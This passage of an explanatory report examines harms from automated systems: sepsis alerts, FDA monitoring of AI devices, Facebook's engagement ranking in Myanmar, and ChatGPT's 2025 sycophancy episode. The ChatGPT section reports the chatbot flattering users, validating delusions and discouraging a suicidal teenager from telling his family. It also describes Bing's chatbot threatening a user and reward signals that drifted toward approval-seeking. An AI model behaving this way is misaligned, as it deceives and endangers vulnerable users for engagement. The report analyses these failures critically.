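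In 2026 Patel and colleagues pooled the independent evaluations of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Vaidya reported that an Epic spokesperson replied that the review mostly covered older models and that Epic, like the review, advises customers to test models locally. The reply is a fair defense of version 2, but it does not help patients in hospitals that still use version 1. Health systems also commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without local testing, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues.

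### The FDA's monitoring project

Evidence from use is also scarce for the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every such device cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on patient outcomes such as death or readmission. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that about 9 percent of FDA-approved AI models had plans for monitoring after release.

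After its advisers met in November 2024, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. In December ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and post the results on public dashboards, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the results will not be available soon.

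This work may be harder for an outside body than for a manufacturer. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study using retinal photographs, found effective ways to detect clinically relevant shifts but noted that they require technical knowledge of the product. This is less of an obstacle in the European Union, where the manufacturer is responsible for monitoring.

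The ECRI project will collect evidence, but hospitals will still have to decide when to turn a device off. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged them to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Michigan had a committee with that authority in 2020, so when nurses complained, it could stop the alerts within a month of the first COVID-19 admission.

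## Facebook's ranking system in Myanmar

People in Myanmar who objected to what Facebook was spreading had no committee like Michigan's to turn to. They began warning the company in 2013, but it took no large-scale action against the military's accounts until August 2018. A year earlier, the army had begun "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. At least 10,000 people died and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the November 2026 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide.

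Hatred of the Rohingya was much older than Facebook. The company, now called Meta, had designed its feed to keep people reading and responding. Critics say this design gave hateful posts in Myanmar a much larger audience than they would otherwise have had.

### How a feed ranks posts

A user's friends, groups and pages publish more in a day than the user will read, so Facebook puts the posts in order. For each post, its software predicts the probability that this user will like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

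score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. The probabilities come from past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights. In 2018 it gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. The full formula also had multipliers for how closely the people involved were connected.

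*Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling by the US Ninth Circuit appeals court on a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, illustrates the refugees' theory with two posts: a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false claim that the Rohingya are plotting against Buddhists. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Recipe | Rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 2% (love) | 6% (anger) |
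| Chance of a significant comment | 0.5% | 3% |
| Score if every action counts one point | 0.225 | 0.14 |
| Score with the 2018 weights | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Score with the 2018 weights, but zero for anger | 0.45 | 0.95 |

More people respond to the recipe, but the 2018 weights give the rumour a much higher score. The formula contains nothing about the Rohingya, and a comment calling the rumour a lie raises its score as much as one agreeing with it.

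Two feedback loops can then widen the gap. In the first, readers who see the rumour near the top respond to it, and their responses lead the software to show it to more people. According to the court's summary, the claim alleged this kind of loop on Facebook. In the second, the author notices that the rumour got more attention than the recipe and writes more rumours. This changes what people post, so it can affect even users who read their feeds in chronological order.

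### The 2018 change

In late 2017 Facebook users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. Drawing on internal documents, Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how the company responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions". Facebook announced the change in January 2018 as a way to favour exchanges between friends and family. The metric counted an emoji reaction as five likes because reactions suggested that a post had made a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

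Publishers soon noticed the effect. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post received 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles about animals and self-care did poorly.

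A Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*. This was a correlation, and people also react angrily to accurate news about atrocities. Better evidence came when Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction and such content spread less. The company eventually cut the weight to zero, as *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports. In the example above, however, the rumour still ranks higher without the anger points, because most of its score comes from comments.

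Facebook spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had tested several versions before launch and kept refining the formula in response to research and user feedback, according to a report carried by Canal Meio.

The new metric cannot have caused the killings of August 2017, because Facebook introduced it about five months later. The refugees' lawsuit attributes the harm to an older ranking algorithm, introduced in 2009, which also rewarded engagement. The internal research on anger supports the general mechanism, but it measured later versions of the feed and did not look at Myanmar specifically.

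### What was different in Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had been online until a few years before the violence. A SIM card cost more than $200 under the state telephone monopoly and about $1.50 after foreign companies entered the market in 2014. By 2018 an estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). According to the refugees' lawsuit, Facebook arranged for phones to come with the app preinstalled. United Nations investigators wrote that "for most users Facebook is the Internet", as CyberScoop reported. Someone who doubted a rumour on Facebook was therefore likely to check it on Facebook too.

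Facebook relied on removing posts that broke its rules, regardless of their ranking score. This depended on users reporting posts, reviewers who could read them, and software that could detect them. According to the lawsuit, people could post in Burmese but had to report posts through an English interface. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation, reports that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. Automatic translation was little help to people who didn't speak the language, and it turned a call to kill all the Muslims in Myanmar into a sentence about a rainbow.

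The detection software also had a problem with how computers store Burmese. Most of the world uses Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own number. Many phones in Myanmar used an older system, Zawgyi, which assigns some of the same numbers to different characters. The two systems can also store characters in a different order. For example, one common vowel sign appears to the left of its consonant, and Zawgyi stores the sign first while Unicode stores the consonant first. The same insult could therefore be two different strings of numbers. A filter built to catch it in one system could miss it in the other, and a reviewer whose computer used Unicode might see a Zawgyi post as nonsense.

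Facebook's ranking system operated in Myanmar during an ethnic conflict. Violence between Buddhists and Muslims had killed many people in Rakhine State in 2012, and the law denied most Rohingya citizenship. The army also ran a propaganda operation on Facebook. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) summarizes the International Court of Justice's findings about 43 pages that the military operated or had links to. The commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers, and 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech between July and December 2017.

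Facebook's ranking system worked much the same way in Myanmar as it did elsewhere, but with far weaker safeguards. In the United States, the engagement-ranked feed also promoted angry rumours, but the company had thousands of reviewers who could read them, and users had other sources of news.

### The warnings

Stecklow traces the warnings to November 2013, when the journalist Aela Callan told a Facebook executive about hate speech against Muslims. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told employees at Facebook's headquarters that the site risked playing the role that radio had played in Rwanda, where broadcasters encouraged the 1994 genocide.

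After the Mandalay riots, nobody at Facebook could reasonably call such harm unforeseeable. In the terms used for the loan score, the company had at first failed to foresee a use, but now it knew about the use and did too little.

Facebook was slow to add reviewers for Burmese posts. By June 2018 it had about 60, or one for every 330,000 users, and most of them worked for a contractor in Kuala Lumpur. UN investigators repeatedly reported a post that called for the killing of a human rights worker, and Facebook dismissed their concerns five times, according to The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times over calls for murder* (2018).

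On 27 August 2018, the day the UN's fact-finding mission published its main findings, Facebook banned the commander-in-chief, the army's television network and dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers. It conceded it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018). It planned to have 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of the year.

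Facebook said it had found 52 percent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018 before any user reported it, according to Global Voices. In the third quarter it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content, according to Facebook (2018). Both figures cover only content the company caught, so the share found before a user report could be high even if Facebook missed most of the hate speech.

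Hate speech continues on Facebook. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) identified 612 posts with actionable hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok over a year, and assessed the 232 on Facebook in detail. Because monitors collected the sample by hand, it cannot show whether such posts have become rarer since 2017.

### Hosting, amplifying and causing

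The main investigations support three claims to different degrees: that Facebook hosted hate speech, that it amplified that speech, and that the amplification caused violence that would not otherwise have happened. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

In March 2018 the head of the UN mission, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining" role in the violence, according to TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a 'Determining' Role in Violence*. The mission's report that August was more cautious. According to Silicon Republic, it called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and its response "slow and ineffective", but asked for an investigation into how far posts had led to violence. Those conclusions establish that Facebook hosted the material and failed to remove it, but not how much the posts contributed to the violence.

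Facebook commissioned a *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from BSR, a sustainability and human rights consultancy. BSR worked on it from May to September 2018 and kept control of the contents. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook summarized the report as finding that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using the site to "foment division and incite offline violence". This describes the harm as other people's misuse of the platform, and the remedies that followed were mostly about moderation. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report anodyne and contrasted it with the UN's findings.

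Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" content that incited violence and had substantially increased the risk of mass violence. When Amnesty announced the report, it said that the algorithms and the pursuit of profit had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. Saying that the algorithms contributed to a risk is a weaker claim than saying they caused a massacre, and Amnesty also held the army responsible for the killings.

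Amnesty's evidence from Myanmar includes an internal Facebook document about a video of U Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims. The document attributed more than 70 percent of the video's views to Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else. This shows that Facebook could amplify such material in Myanmar, but not how much it did so before the killings, because the document covers suggestions made after 2017.

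The ICJ treated the military's hate speech as part of the evidence of genocidal intent and found that the campaign, together with discriminatory laws, had created "an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". It voted 14 to one to reject the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide. It had no jurisdiction over Meta and made no finding about the feed. Its evidence also suggests that Facebook could spread content widely just by hosting it, since a page with 2.9 million followers can reach a large audience without help from ranking.

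### What experiments show about amplification

Amplification requires a comparison, usually with a feed that shows posts in order of time:

amplification = views in the ranked feed ÷ views in the chronological feed

A post that gets 50,000 views in one and 20,000 in the other has an amplification of 2.5. Nobody outside the company has published such a figure for anti-Rohingya posts in 2017, so experiments elsewhere are the best substitute.

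Meta and outside academics ran the largest experiment on feed ranking during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave randomly chosen users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the sites. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, which fits the critics' theory, but they also saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. Ranking can therefore promote incivility while suppressing unreliable sources, so whether removing it helps depends on which content is the concern.

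Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had introduced emergency ranking changes around the election, and that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell while these were in force. The experiment was therefore partly comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. This weakens any conclusion that Facebook's normal ranking is harmless, although it doesn't show that the normal version would have changed anyone's attitudes. Wagner (2023), the project's independent observer, wrote in *Independence by permission* of a broader concern that the academics controlled what they published but depended on Meta for access and for knowledge of its systems.

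More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found larger effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what about 800 users saw in the ranked feed with what they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 46 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed hostility to another group, compared with 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. This is direct evidence that engagement ranking can amplify hostility, though it comes from a different platform and six years later.

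*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such content changes attitudes. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign, without the company's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. After about ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among people shown fewer of these posts, and cooled by about the same amount among people shown more. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in the American population. They did not measure how long the effect lasted.

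*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why the 2020 study found so little. In a seven-week experiment with about 5,000 American users, people who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on several issues. Those who switched the other way did not move back, because they kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced its users in a similar way before 2020, turning it off for three months might have changed little. But the X study found no significant effect on hostility between parties in either direction.

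Together, the experiments make Amnesty's claim of amplification plausible, but they do not show how large the effect was in Myanmar. Conditions there differed in ways that could have made it larger or smaller. Americans have other news sources and are used to distrusting posts. The experiments also changed the feeds of individuals while their friends, and the people writing the posts, stayed in the usual system, so they could not measure what happens when a whole country's feed rewards hatred and the people writing posts adapt. An average shift of two points could also hide a much larger shift among the few people prepared to commit violence.

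However, an attitude towards a political party is very different from a killing. Soldiers carried out most of the attacks on the Rohingya, and their commanders had planned operations that did not depend on what the soldiers read. Ranking is more likely to have influenced the civilians who joined in and the public, which largely tolerated the campaign. No experiment could ethically test this, so the nearest evidence is observational. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in places with heavy Facebook use when hostility to refugees was high online, and that internet and Facebook outages weakened this link. The study links violence to Facebook access, but it can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the posts.

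### Meta's defence and the lawsuits

According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), Meta has long said that Facebook was a neutral platform, that malicious people misused it, and that Meta failed to moderate it adequately. Meta thus admits that it failed to remove posts but rejects responsibility for promoting them.

Two Rohingya women sued the company in California on behalf of a wider group of refugees, seeking at least $150 billion. A trial judge dismissed the case because they had filed too late. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The court held that recommending posts is part of publishing, and that the algorithm was neutral because it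 did not treat anti-Rohingya content differently from other content. Since the case never reached a trial, the court assumed that the refugees' allegations were true and did not decide whether Facebook had contributed to the violence.

A ranking formula can be neutral in this legal sense and still cause harm. The formula in the worked example is also neutral, and it puts the rumour first. All three judges wrote or joined opinions saying that their court's precedents had stretched Section 230 too far, and two urged the full court to reconsider whether the law should protect recommendations. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, thought the facts made a straightforward case for immunity. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide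 Ruling*.

The refugees might have done better with a narrower complaint about Facebook's reporting tool. They had also alleged that users could not report posts in Burmese, but the court ruled that they had forfeited the argument by not defending it in their reply brief. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc*, a case about sex trafficking on Instagram, that Section 230 does not bar a claim over an inadequate reporting tool, because Meta could improve the tool without monitoring users' posts. The decision still protected Meta's recommendation algorithms.

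A similar suit is pending in Kenya. Abrham Meareg, whose father was shot dead in Ethiopia in October 2021, says that Facebook promoted posts calling for the killing and ignored his requests to remove them. He filed the case in 2022, and no court had heard it by August 2026, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026).

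## ChatGPT as a confidant

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting its release, because the update had made the chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI responded far faster than Facebook had in Myanmar, but people had been confiding in OpenAI's models for about five years by then, and some of the company's employees had warned that this could harm users. The version OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits now blame ChatGPT for suicides and delusions.

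ChatGPT launched in November 2022 as a general assistant for tasks such as writing, coding and looking things up. After a later update, the model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. This does little harm when it overpraises a cover letter, but the risk is greater when someone asks whether to stop taking their medication, or whether they are right to think their family is plotting against them.

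### Replika and Bing

In 2020 OpenAI was already selling other companies access to its language model. One customer was Replika, an app in which people create a chatbot friend. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

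OpenAI had not trained the model to provide therapy. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how it answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that some of its answers were dangerous. In memos and on Slack, Krueger and others argued that it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". The ban did not address the dependence that users described on the forums, which can develop without erotic messages.

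In early 2023 Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the Bing chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to a few turns. The episode started another discussion inside OpenAI, about how such models might manipulate people. OpenAI therefore had evidence before ChatGPT was a year old that people could become attached to a chatbot, and that a chatbot could behave much worse in a long conversation than in a short one.

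### From schoolwork to personal advice

Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 to get help with schoolwork. By March 2025 he was talking to it about suicide. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes people seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT as "something we didn't see as much even a year ago" and concedes that this use "wasn't a primary focus". The practice has since become common. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a poll in which 27 percent of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

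Meanwhile, OpenAI was measuring how often people came back. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that this was controversial among researchers used to judging a system by its abilities. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. A spokesperson said the company pays attention to this figure because it shows that people find ChatGPT useful enough to return. But the figure doesn't distinguish a student who returns with another essay from someone who returns for hours every day because they have stopped talking to their friends.

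### How the update changed the model

OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, since May 2024. To make such an update, it first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. One signal might rate whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users like it. If *r* is the rating from each signal and *w* is its weight, the total is roughly:

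reward = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

Facebook's ranking score has the same form, but it decides which posts people see, while a reward changes what the model writes.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. One user mockingly asked the updated ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential".

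OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals, so suppose that the main signal rates an honest answer about the cafe at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, which gives the honest answer a lead of 0.3. The new signal has a weight of 0.3 and rates the honest answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. Adding it brings the totals to 0.95 and 0.77, so the honest answer's lead falls to 0.18. Two more changes that each reduce the lead by 0.12 would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06.

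Anyone who tested these three changes separately would have found that the model still preferred honesty. OpenAI believes something like this happened with its update, which combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

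An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People usually rate an answer just after reading it, before they have acted on it. Someone may give a thumbs-up to an encouraging reply about a bad business plan and lose their savings months later, but the thumbs-up stays in the training data.

### The tests it passed

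OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and used several kinds of checks to choose between them. The company called the winner HH internally.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
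| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| "Vibe check" | Experts' impressions after long use | It felt "slightly off" |

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the formal evaluations that could delay a launch measured it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

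The A/B test could not fill this gap because it counted thumbs-ups, and the update had been trained partly on thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing. A hospital would have the same problem if it trained a sepsis alarm on billing codes and then checked it against billing codes.

The only warning came from people's impressions of the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language, and they set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which testers were concerned about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Managers chose the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

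### Four days in April

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached all users the next day. Complaints began immediately. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was not acceptable. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

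The company promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and sycophancy, as reasons to block a launch, even if an A/B test looked good. It had expected this update to be subtle and had said little about it in advance, so it also promised to announce small updates.

The previous version, a March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to revert to an even earlier version because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

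Some of the worst reported harm therefore had nothing to do with HH. In March, Altman and other executives had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before HH was released. HH was so flattering that users made fun of it, which is probably why OpenAI reacted within days. GG's flattery was milder, and people who found it convincing had little reason to complain. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not tell how many such people there were.

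### Studies of heavy use

OpenAI had begun to study its users' emotional attachment only the year before. In May 2024 it demonstrated a voice mode that sighed, paused for breath and sounded flirtatious, and outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it every day in a month-long trial.

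In the trial, researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and asked them about matters such as loneliness and dependence on the chatbot. The researchers had expected voice to matter, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

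A link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness does not establish that heavy use made people lonelier, because lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot more. The link could appear even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely users become heavy users, but only a tenth of the others do. There are then 180 heavy users, 100 of them lonely, and 820 light users, 100 of them lonely. Loneliness affects 56 percent of the heavy users and 12 percent of the light ones.

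Random assignment solves this problem for voice but not for the amount of use, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Asking about loneliness at the start helps, but someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become both lonelier and a heavier user. A better test would randomly limit some people's time with the chatbot. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using it for a month was good or bad for the average person. It took place before GG and HH existed, so its results could understate the effect of a more sycophantic model.

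The correlation is still concerning even if loneliness comes before heavy use, because it means the people who spend the most time with ChatGPT, and receive its flattery most often, include a large share of those already struggling.

### Deaths and delusions

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The chatbot told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and that he should alert national security agencies. When Adam Raine talked about suicide, ChatGPT occasionally suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

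After his parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If the user has spent 200 messages developing a theory and the model has agreed with most of them, an objection in message 201 would contradict nearly everything above it. The user takes each agreement as confirmation and makes a bolder claim. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that constant validation is most dangerous for people already prone to delusional thinking.

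Secrecy can add to the danger. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. ChatGPT at that time could only reply, whereas a friend can call for help or visit.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group whose lawyers represent many of the plaintiffs, announced three lawsuits involving people who were using ChatGPT that year. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that it drew him into increasingly dark philosophical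 conversations, and did not end them or alert anyone when he mentioned suicide. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering.

These are allegations, and the descriptions come from the plaintiffs' side. The saved conversations are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, better than anything available about what people in Myanmar saw on Facebook, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some will have a crisis for unrelated reasons while using it. A person who is becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. The case for causation is stronger when someone had no earlier symptoms and the delusion began with an idea the chatbot introduced.

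### The lawsuits

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 cases together under one judge on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported the move, while Adam Raine's father opposed it. By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that month to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By 1 December there were 33. Judge Ethan Schulman is handling the cases in San Francisco. Some of the claims also name Microsoft, and the litigation could last for years.

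The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. In the petition that led to the order, their lawyers list design features that they say create dependence: memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, insistence on continuing the conversation, and availability at any hour. They also say OpenAI tested the product too little and failed to warn people about it.

In its filings, OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is "a software-based service", not a product, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The distinction matters because the maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, meaning it must pay even if it took reasonable care. Courts have disagreed about similar claims against social media companies. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated another company's chatbot, Character.AI,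 as a product for the purposes of a case over a teenager's suicide, because the complaint focused on specific design features.

A design claim is harder to prove for a language model than for a car, because nobody at OpenAI wrote the disputed sentences. The plaintiffs have to connect those sentences to a decision that OpenAI could have made differently. OpenAI's own account of the April update helps them by describing such a decision, but only for the few days when HH was in use. The plaintiffs would need similar evidence about GG and later models.

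OpenAI also disputes that it caused these harms or could have foreseen them. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family, it denied causing Adam's death, attributed the death partly to unforeseeable misuse of ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. In a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

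Some of these claims may depend on what the company knew. According to the Daily Journal, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause another wrongful death suit while the California cases were pending, explaining that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about. Those risks might differ between users who harm themselves and users who harm others.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the same month that several states sent the company a subpoena about the safety of its users. On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated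 users to increase engagement.

This approach avoids some of the families' difficulties, because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public doesn't have to prove what caused a particular death. California followed on 16 November with a suit that calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and covers its development of advanced AI more broadly (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Oregon sued over child safety the next day (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026). When the subpoena arrived in June, OpenAI said that it took the states' concerns seriously and already had measures in place to protect users (PBS, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

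### GPT-5 and the end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, praised its specific advice but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises significantly better, but it still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

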